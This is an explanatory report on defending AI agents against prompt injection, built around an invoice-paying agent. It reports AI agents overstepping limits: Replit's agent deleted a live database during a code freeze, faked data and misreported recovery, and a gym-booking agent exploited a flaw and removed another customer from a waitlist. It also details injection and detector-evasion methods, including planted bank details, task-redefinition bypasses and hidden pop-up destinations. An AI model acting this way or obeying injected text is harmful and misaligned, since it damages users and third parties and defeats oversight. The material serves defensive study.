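Some harms are difficult to express as a rule about tool calls. For example, the invoice agent might tell a manager that a colleague has verified a false invoice, and no payment rule would block that message. Filters can help because they examine the text itself and estimate whether it contains something unwanted. Some search for patterns, such as card numbers, while others use a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories.

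Depending on the workflow, a filter can check content before the model reads it, or check a message or tool call before it takes effect. For the invoice agent, a personal-data filter belongs on outgoing mail, because on incoming mail it could remove the bank details that the agent has to compare with the supplier's record. A filter for harmful content, such as abuse or threats, matters more for an agent that talks to customers. An off-task filter compares a proposed output with the assigned job, and might flag the attempt to renew a software subscription. Prompt-injection detectors are also filters, but attackers try to fool them.

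Every filter makes two kinds of error. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses. Suppose the agent sends 10,000 emails, of which 20 disclose another supplier's bank details. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10% would catch 18 of the 20. It would also hold about 100 harmless emails, so most of the emails staff had to review would be false alarms. Classifiers also add delay and computing costs to every check.

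Even a very accurate filter is a poor barrier against someone who can keep trying. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a check refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. A company can use a filter to redact a message, hold it for review or raise an alert, but a payment should also have to pass a check that doesn't depend on an estimate.

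### Two failures without an attacker

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which writes applications from plain-language requests, deleted a customer's live database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. He had also repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry. The agent also produced fake data and told him that he could not restore the database. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the loss as permanent, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

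The code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible" and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With a credential that worked only on a development copy, the agent could have run the same command without touching the live data. It could still have made up test results, since that required no special access.

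In the second incident, a user asked an agent to book a popular morning gym class in Australia. The agent was OpenClaw, running Anthropic's Claude, according to *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user* (Sharma, 2026). It found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without being asked. *Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi* (Demir, 2026) reported that the agent said it did this to test its abilities and could not restore the entry. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) presented the case as an example of the risk that agents achieve a goal through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention.

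The most effective limit would have been in the gym's booking system. News Radio KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026) traces the incident to that system's authorization checks. If the system had checked whether the customer was allowed to change another customer's entry or book so far ahead, it would have refused both actions. Limiting the agent's network destinations would not have helped, because the agent needed to reach the gym's site to do its job.

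The user could have given the agent a narrower tool that accepted only his own membership, one class and a date within the normal booking period. This would have worked only if the agent had no other way to send requests to the site. For agents that control a browser, Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the requests a browser sends instead of individual clicks. It is hard to tell what a click will do from its position on the screen, but a rule can block a request to cancel a booking.

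After the incident, ASD repeated its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions. A gym booking probably looked low-risk to the user, but the task's low stakes did not limit what the agent could do. The approval advice is therefore more useful here, provided the agent has to stop and ask for approval before it acts.

### Do strict limits break useful work?

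Guardrails can block legitimate work, and the AgentDyn results are the best evidence of this. With GPT-4o, a defence that removes apparently irrelevant tools before the task begins reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.3% to 8.3%, because it also removed tools that the agent needed later. OpenAI gives no figures on how often such friction pushes staff towards unsupervised tools, but a finance clerk with 200 unpaid invoices and an agent that refuses to process half of them would have an obvious reason to use one.

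Using filters instead might not avoid the problem. In the same tests, a prompt-injection detector from ProtectAI reduced completed tasks to zero, even with no attack, because it could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. The benchmark told agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation. In a real company, the agent could ask a person to allow a blocked action, which would save some of the lost work but take staff time.

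A company can reduce the friction by fitting the limits to the workflow. Before enforcing a new rule, it can test the rule on last month's invoices to see which legitimate payments would have been refused. For each refusal by the live system, OpenAI recommends telling operators which limit applied and what evidence would justify an exception. Any exception should expire after a set time, so that one unusual invoice doesn't permanently widen the agent's access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as the share of attacks prevented.

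Some limits block very little useful work. The invoice agent never needs to delete a database or contact an unknown server, so blocking those actions gives staff no reason to avoid using the agent. A $5,000 payment cap would block useful work if a fifth of the company's invoices were larger. In that case, the company should raise the cap for well-established suppliers or send larger payments to a person for approval.

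## Why does prompt injection work, and how far do trained models and detectors resist it?

A language model receives its instructions and the content it processes as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence enforces which part has authority. An attacker who can write some of the content can therefore influence what the model does. Developers try to prevent this by training models to rank instructions by source, marking content from outsiders, and scanning that content with detectors. These defences stop many attacks, and the best models of late 2026 resist far more than models did a year earlier. But all three defences depend on a model's judgement, and attackers who adapt to a defence usually find a way past it.

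### How a planted sentence becomes a payment request

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each step, the harness assembles the prompt as one long series of tokens. The model predicts a likely next token, adds it to the series and repeats this until it has written a message or a tool call.

The harness uses special tokens to mark where the company's instructions end and where a tool result begins, and training makes the model sensitive to them. But these tokens influence the prediction in the same way as the rest of the text, and no separate component checks whether a sentence that changed the output came from someone entitled to give orders.

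Suppose, as before, that an attacker sends an invoice in a real supplier's name with a sentence giving a new bank account. Once the agent has opened the invoice and looked up the supplier's record, the prompt contains both the verified account number and the attacker's.

The amount matches a purchase order, so the model starts to write a payment request. In the account field, it could plausibly write either the verified number, which the company's instructions make more likely, or the attacker's number, which the planted sentence makes more likely. If the planted sentence has the stronger effect, the model writes a correctly formatted request to pay the attacker. Only controls outside the model can then stop the payment.

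Real invoices contain instructions that the agent should follow, such as to pay by a certain date or quote a reference number with the payment, so the model can't ignore every instruction in an invoice. It has to distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones, and the attacker chooses words that will mislead it.

### EchoLeak

In 2025, a flaw that security researchers named EchoLeak showed that prompt injection was also a danger outside laboratory tests. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and documents. An outsider could plant instructions in an email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The instructions could then make Copilot put internal data into the web address of an image, and loading the image would send the data to the attacker.

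The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites the case as evidence that an indirect injection can steal data with no user interaction. Microsoft had a detector for injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by wording the email as if addressing its human recipient. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. That closed one route out of Copilot, but it could not change the underlying weakness that the model reads outsiders' email and the user's request together.

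### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Software engineers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type something that the database runs as part of that command. This attack, called SQL injection, has a reliable fix, the parameterised query. The developer sends the command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as data even if it looks like a command.

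In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that it is quite possible nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. Engineers can enforce the separation between commands and data in a database because it handles them differently, but a language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. Training, marking and detection are all attempts to impose that distinction. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

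This argument explains why better wording or one more filter is unlikely to be a complete defence. It applies to current models and doesn't rule out a future design that keeps authority separate from content.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable. He therefore thinks a company should plan for the worst case, in which the attacker controls the agent's tools directly. He recommends putting more effort into safeguards that don't rely on a model, including architectures such as CaMeL, and says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

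Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after most websites had come to depend on unprotected databases. David C fears that companies will repeat this mistake by building language models into most of their software before they deal with prompt injection.

### Training models to rank instructions

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to prioritise instructions by source, typically the developer's first, the user's second and tool results last. The training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked source when two sources conflict. The training examples also include harmless requests from lower-ranked sources, because otherwise the model might learn to refuse too much. In an example for the invoice agent, a supplier's document might ask for payment to a new account, and the correct response would be to keep using the verified account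 and report the request.

StruQ, short for structured queries, brings the training closer to the SQL fix. It reserves special markers to separate instructions from data, and ordinary software removes any copies of those markers from the data so that an outsider can't forge them. The developers then train the model on examples where the data contains planted instructions and the correct answer ignores them. The software enforces the removal of the markers, but nothing forces the model to ignore any planted instructions that remain in the data.

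SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers, one that carries out the legitimate task and one that follows the planted instruction. The training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta SecAlign applies this method to openly available models, including for agents that use tools.

All this training happens before the company uses the model, so it adds no check to each invoice and needs no work from the company. Its weakness is that the model learns from attacks its developers thought of, and an attacker can write a different one.

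### Marking untrusted content

A company that can't retrain a model can still change how the harness presents untrusted content. Spotlighting, a set of techniques from Microsoft, makes that content look different from the rest of the prompt. The harness can put delimiters around the text, insert an unusual character between its words, or encode all of it in another form. The company also explains the marking in the prompt and tells the model not to follow instructions inside marked text.

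Inserting a character between words has an advantage over delimiters, because an attacker can fake a closing delimiter to make it look as if the invoice has ended. Encoding separates the texts even more clearly, but weaker models may misread an amount when they decode the invoice.

Prompt sandwiching is similar to spotlighting but simpler. The harness repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, so the invoice is not the last thing the model reads before it acts.

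Marking outside content takes little effort, and David C notes that even simple tags around it can help. But nothing forces the model to follow the instruction to distrust marked text.

### Detecting hostile text

Most prompt-injection detectors are small classifiers trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. If a detector flags an invoice, for example, the harness can withhold it from the agent and send it to a clerk.

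The simplest detectors search for suspicious phrases, and David C advises companies to be wary of them because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Trained classifiers recognise more variations, but a planted instruction need not look hostile. A note that a supplier has changed banks could be genuine, and its wording alone can't show whether it is. If a company makes its detector stricter, it will flag more genuine invoices, and the ProtectAI detector's result on AgentDyn shows how much useful work such errors can stop.

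Known-answer detection uses a second model to check a document, such as an invoice, before the agent handles it. The second model receives a secret word, an instruction to repeat the word and ignore whatever follows, and then the text of the invoice. If the model repeats the word, the check treats the invoice as safe. If it doesn't, the invoice probably contains an instruction that the model followed instead. For this check, DataSentinel uses a model trained to be especially sensitive to injections, and its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks.

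The checking model reads its own instructions and the hostile text in one prompt, so the attacker can influence the check as well as the agent. The check also measures only whether the text disrupts one artificial task, so text that lets the model repeat the secret word but still redirects the agent's real task will pass. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) exploited DataSentinel with text that redefined the assigned task instead of openly replacing it. Their attack got past the check in every case, and the model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

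### What adaptive attackers did to 12 defences

The DataSentinel result was part of a larger experiment by Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They objected that developers usually test defences with a fixed set of old attacks or a generic search that uses little computing power, whereas a real attacker sees the defence first and adapts the attack to it. So they tried to break 12 published defences, tailoring their attacks to each one.

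Ten of the 12 addressed prompt injection. The other two mainly addressed jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material from a model. The researchers had four kinds of attack available. Three were automated and repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and improved the most promising ones. For the fourth, they held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

The table shows how much adaptation changed the results for four of the defences.

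| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% successful | Over 95% successful |
| Prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% successful | Over 95% successful |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% successful | 96% successful |
| DataSentinel | Almost none missed | Bypassed in every case |

StruQ also failed in every case tested. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four classifiers, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. MELON, another defence, runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request, and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Attacks designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and those designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time, by telling the model to behave differently in the second run.

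The successful attacks were often unremarkable. Some presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, which explains why restating that task helped so little. Others imitated a message from the system's operators or cited an invented company policy. StruQ removes forged markers, but ordinary sentences in an official style evidently worked without them.

People were better at prompt injection than the automated methods. In a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the competition's participants together succeeded in all of them.

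These figures probably overstate the danger from an ordinary criminal. The researchers assumed plentiful computing power, and in the detector tests their program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who emails false invoices would usually learn only whether the money arrived. The researchers also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. Still, a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is almost worthless as evidence that a defence will resist an attacker who adapts. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks, although stacking several did not solve the problem.

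### Pop-ups with a hidden destination

Agents that use websites can also take in hostile content through screenshots. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested attacks that used ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again or a security check. The pop-up's button led to a harmful destination that appeared in the page's code but not on the screen.

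The test used 360 attack pages built from ten real websites, six kinds of pop-up and three harmful outcomes: downloading a file, typing into a false sign-in page, and granting a permission. Half the pages were for agents that receive only screenshots, and half for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attacking program was given details of how each defence worked, but not its internal numbers, and could revise a page over up to ten rounds.

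The attacks caused the harmful outcome an average of 91.87% of the time across ten defence set-ups for the screenshot agents, and 91.99% across 11 set-ups for the other agents. The defences included warnings in the prompt, detectors, and a guard that compared each proposed action with the user's task. Pages that worked against one agent also worked against others without changes, so an attacker could test them on a private copy of an agent before targeting a company's.

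The experiment defined "harmful outcome" broadly. An agent failed the sign-in test if it typed anything, even if that wasn't a real password, and failed the download test if it requested a file, whether or not it opened it. The attacking program also received each defence's explanations, which a company would not normally reveal. Even so, the experiment shows that a detector given only the screenshot can't assess a destination that the screenshot doesn't show. An enforced list of permitted network destinations could still block it.

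### What developers report about current models

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. Attack success rates in recent cards are much lower than those in the experiments above, and most come from tests of the model's own resistance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model matches or beats Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it covers, but that it is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0% succeeded after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Earlier in September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

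In figures OpenAI published in October 2026, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its ranking of instructions but only 97.13% of indirect injections, according to Cross. About one indirect injection in 35 therefore succeeded. The indirect figure matters more for an agent that reads invoices from outsiders.

The number of attempts and the type of task can change a result enormously, as the figures for several Claude models show. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, the coding-test figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026), and the rest come from The Decoder.

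| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
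| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of how a single figure can mislead. Most attacks on it through a graphical interface eventually succeeded, even with safeguards, although the coding result alone would have suggested that the model was immune.

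The meaning of an attack success rate also depends on what it counts. In a browser test that gives an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, Anthropic calculates the rate as a share of all the attacks the model encountered. That rate can be low even when the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is much higher. Fable 5's 0.41% would be excellent if it were the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, but if it were the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

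### Are better models solving the problem?

There is a good case that they are. A third of attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 after ten attempts, compared with 2.0% against Opus 5 after 15. The two Gray Swan tests may not be equally hard, but the improvement is large. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports an even better result for Claude Mythos Preview, with 0.1% of single attacks succeeding across 19 scenarios and a rate still close to zero after 100 attempts. Perfection may also be the wrong standard, since companies keep their finance departments even though clerks sometimes pay false invoices.

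However, text that works against one model may work at every company that uses it, whereas an attacker has to deceive each clerk separately. Sending another invoice also costs almost nothing, and the developer's tests can't include every kind of attack. The security company PromptArmor says the attacks in its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, succeed on leading models from every provider, and that no other known benchmark has had any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but if this is right, other tests had given that model a perfect score while working attacks existed.

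A more resistant model is still worth paying for. If an agent receives 50 hostile invoices in a year and each has the 2.87% chance of success implied by GPT-6 Sol's score, one or two will lead to a request to pay a criminal. If a third of the attacks succeeded, there would be about 17 such requests. Better models make attacks succeed less often, but the limits the company enforces still determine how much a successful attack can cost.

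## Can the design of a workflow keep injected text from causing harm?

A good design can prevent much of the harm, even when an attacker fools the model. The company assumes this will sometimes happen and arranges the workflow so that untrusted content cannot authorise a consequential action. In tests, such designs stopped most attacks that tried to add an action the user never requested. They are less effective when an attacker supplies a false value, such as a bank account number, for an action the agent was already going to take. They can also fail at tasks where the agent must decide what to do from what it reads.

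### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick check of a proposed design. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously, and that a person should supervise it or another reliable check should be in place. The rule builds on the "lethal trifecta", but its third property covers any change the agent can make, as well as messages to outsiders. It therefore includes a payment to an attacker, even if no private data leaves the company.

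The invoice agent has all three properties. It needs suppliers' invoices and the company's purchase orders to do its job, so the practical choice is to restrict the third property by having the agent prepare payments and a person release them.

Meta also lets a company split the work between sessions, each starting with an empty context window. For example, one session could read the invoice and another could pay it. This helps only if the material passed between them can't carry instructions. If the first session hands over a free-text summary, the attacker's words may reach the second.

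The rule addresses only the most serious results of prompt injection. Meta notes that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, and that a user might blindly confirm a warning. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a similar rule and warns that an attacker may find a way to manipulate input that a company once considered safe.

### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six patterns gives up some flexibility.

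| Pattern | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A clerk asks about an invoice, and the model picks "show payment status" |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | The agent commits to its steps before it opens the invoice |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document, and a later step combines the answers | One model per attachment answers whether it is an invoice, yes or no |
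| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | The second model extracts the amount, but the first never sees the invoice |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to a model without tools | The program fetches the order, extracts the invoice details and requests the payment |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes text from the prompt once it has served its purpose | A supplier's question becomes a database search, and the software deletes the question before the model replies |

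The map-reduce pattern can limit the harm from injected text by restricting what the model that reads it can return. If that model can answer only yes or no when asked whether an attachment is an invoice, the worst a hostile attachment can do at that step is get itself counted as one. An attacker could achieve the same by sending an ordinary-looking invoice.

The number of suitable patterns depends on the job. In ten case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found three patterns that suited an email and calendar assistant, but only one, the dual LLM pattern, that suited a software-engineering agent.

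### One hostile invoice in three designs

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay for purchase order 4471, for $1,840 of stationery. An attacker has sent an invoice for this order with a false bank account number and an instruction to email the company's supplier list to an outside address.

In the first design, the model makes a fixed plan before it opens the invoice: find the order, read the invoice, pay, and mark the order as paid. The hostile text in the invoice may well mislead the model, but the harness runs only the planned steps. None of them sends an email, so the supplier list stays private. However, the model still fills in the payment details, and if it copies the account number from the invoice, the attacker gets $1,840.

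In the second design, a quarantined model with no tools reads the invoice, while a privileged model plans the work and requests tools without seeing the invoice. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, stores the extracted account number under a name such as `$ACCOUNT`. The privileged model requests a payment to `$ACCOUNT`, and the orchestrator inserts the real number when it calls the payment tool. The instruction about the supplier list never reaches a model that could act on it, but `$ACCOUNT` still contains the attacker's account number.

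CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps the two models and adds a check on where each value came from. The privileged model turns the clerk's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
order   = find_purchase_order("4471")
invoice = read_invoice("4471")
details = quarantined_model("Extract account and amount", invoice)
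send_payment(details.account, details.amount)
```

An interpreter, also ordinary software, runs the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the call, its inputs and their tags against a policy, and allows or denies the call. The company's policy might require the account in any payment to come from the supplier database. `details.account` came from the invoice, so the interpreter would refuse the payment.

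| Design | What reads the invoice | What can act | The emailed list | The false account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed plan | The agent's model | The same model, within the plan | Blocked | Paid if the model copies it |
| Two models | The quarantined model | The privileged model, through the orchestrator | Blocked | Paid if the plan uses it |
| CaMeL | The quarantined model | The interpreter, subject to policies | Blocked | Refused by the policy |

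The first two designs would also avoid the false account if their plans took the account number from the supplier's record. CaMeL's policy matters when the planning model picks the wrong source.

The list of verified accounts described earlier would also stop this payment, but tracking sources helps in a case the list misses. If the attacker controls another supplier on the list, an invoice for the stationery order could give that supplier's account. The account would pass the list check because it is verified, but it would fail a source check because the number came from the invoice.

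### How FIDES labels data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older security technique that labels data and tracks the labels as software uses the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to agents in FIDES, a system from Microsoft.

Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and data is untrusted if an attacker could have written or changed it. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

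When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result z gets the stricter label in both respects:

```
integrity(z) = T if x and y are both T, otherwise U
readers(z)   = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

The symbol ∩ means the readers who are on both lists. If finance and purchasing may read a price list, and finance and legal may read a contract, only finance may read a summary of the two.

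FIDES then checks each tool call against a policy. One kind of policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the request and all its inputs are trusted. The request takes its label from everything in the planning model's context at that moment, so one untrusted email in the context makes the request untrusted. A second kind lets a call send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. A company can require either or both for outgoing messages.

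FIDES keeps the context trusted by hiding an untrusted tool result in a named variable, much as the two-model design does. The table shows two possible payments for order 4471.

| | Allowed payment | Refused payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning model's context | T: the clerk's request and the order, with the invoice hidden | T: the same |
| Account number | T: from the supplier's record | U: from the invoice |
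| Amount | T: from the order | T: from the order |
| Combined label | T | U |
| Result | The supplier receives $1,840 | FIDES blocks the call |

The clerk has to give the order number in the request. If the agent looked up the order using a number on the invoice, the order would also become untrusted, because the attacker would have influenced which record the database returned.

These rules also block some correct payments. If the planning model opens the invoice itself, its context becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks even a payment to the supplier's verified account. One workaround is to ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the invoice is for $1,840. A policy can accept that answer because one bit is too small to carry an instruction. The attacker might still cause a wrong answer, but at worst the right supplier would be paid the right amount before it was due.

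CaMeL is stricter than FIDES because its plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the planner inspect a result and accept the restrictions that follow (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*).

### How well do CaMeL and FIDES work?

Both did well in their developers' tests on AgentDojo. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded, according to Narisetty and colleagues. It used almost three times as much input and output text as the undefended agent.

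Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening hidden text and acting on it.

Completed work fell by more than it did with CaMeL. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
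| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The completion rate fell by almost half in banking, the category closest to the invoice agent. Many of these failures were by design, because a typical task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a transfer, and FIDES is meant to prevent that. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, recovered some of the loss outside banking and completed 68% of the travel tasks under FIDES.

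Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons make the ordinary agent look more useful than it would be in practice, because a company would require a person to approve each consequential action by an undefended agent. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, 59.1%. Prudentia gives the planner information about the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily.

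Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a document instead of approving each action based on it. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But an endorsement makes everything in the document trusted, so a clerk who endorsed the hostile invoice would also be vouching for its account number.

### Do these designs withstand an attacker who adapts?

Nobody has yet properly tested most of these systems. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues pointed out that the main evidence for CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems came from fixed lists of attacks, as did the evidence that had made prompt-injection detectors look strong. They proposed an adaptive test for the whole group but ran it only on Progent, the permission system described earlier.

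The tests used one small model and the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo categories. In the banking tasks, attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time with no defence, 1.9% with Progent, and 3.7% with Progent when the attack was adapted to it. The last two figures are too close to show a real difference. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so they provide no evidence about the defence.

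The researchers did not test attacks that used only permitted actions, or attacks that a program had optimised using the model's internal values. Their result is encouraging for enforced rules in general, but it doesn't show whether CaMeL or FIDES would withstand a determined attacker.

### What happens when the task changes along the way?

Planning in advance works badly if the agent can't know what steps it will need. AgentDyn, the benchmark on which Progent blocked much of the useful work, tests this. Li and colleagues designed its 60 open-ended tasks so that agents have to change their plans in response to what they find. Ma and colleagues count only 18 tasks that the user's request fully specifies. Another 30 leave an input open, and 12 leave the choice of action open.

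CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any model that Li and colleagues tried. No attack succeeded either, but the same would be true of an agent that did nothing. The set-up may be partly responsible for the failures, since CaMeL did not complete even the 18 fully specified tasks. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because they would have had to write extensive policies for each group of tasks.

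Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on tasks that require the agent to use what it reads. They found that many defences look effective on older benchmarks because they suppress outside content, an approach that fails when the task depends on that content.

### PACE

A newer system, from October 2026, tries to avoid this trade-off by letting the agent plan freely and checking each tool call just before it runs. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, the system first freezes the call's inputs so that nothing can change them during the check. It then asks two questions:

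- Could untrusted or secret data have influenced this call through a recorded chain of earlier steps?
- Did the user's request authorise this effect, on this resource, with these inputs and within this budget?

The second check uses permissions that software derives from the user's authenticated request, so text written by a model can't widen them. For order 4471, those permissions would cover a payment but not an email containing the supplier list. If the first check blocks a call but the second finds it authorised, PACE can allow the call.

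The researchers compared PACE with CaMeL on AgentDyn using newer models. Each cell gives the attack success rate for the most effective group of attacks, followed by the share of tasks completed.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 32.5%, 63.4% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.5%, 65.0% | 5.5%, 3.8% | 0.06%, 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5%, 74.8% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 73.6% |

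Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons, and it lowered the task completion rate by at most three percentage points. In a small adaptive test, attackers had up to 50 tries at each of 30 goals that the user had not authorised. They achieved 21 of the goals against an undefended agent and none against PACE. With only 30 goals, the attackers' true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

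PACE looks like the best available answer for open-ended tasks, but the evidence has gaps. The mathematical guarantees apply to a stricter version than the one tested, which can restore calls that the first check blocked. In a separate experiment on a subset of cases, PACE halved the share of AgentDyn tasks completed, from 66.7% to 33.3%. With only the first check switched on, the agent completed none of them. PACE's usefulness therefore depends on the second check, which in turn depends on how well the software translates a request into permissions.

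The same tests produced much worse results for the older systems than their developers had reported. On AgentDojo, the most effective attacks succeeded against CaMeL 36.1% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna. On WASP, a set of website tasks, attacks succeeded more often with FIDES than with no defence. Kolluri and colleagues had found that Prudentia, which is built on FIDES, blocked every attack on WASP. The PACE researchers were testing competitors to their own system, and differences in labels, policies or scoring could explain much of the gap. A company would face the same difficulty, because it also has to write labels and policies for a system that somebody else designed.

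### A false value can pass every check on the plan

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that change which tools an agent uses from attacks that corrupt the inputs to those tools. Fixed plans and separate models mainly address the first kind. The false account number is the second kind, because the agent performs exactly the steps the clerk wanted.

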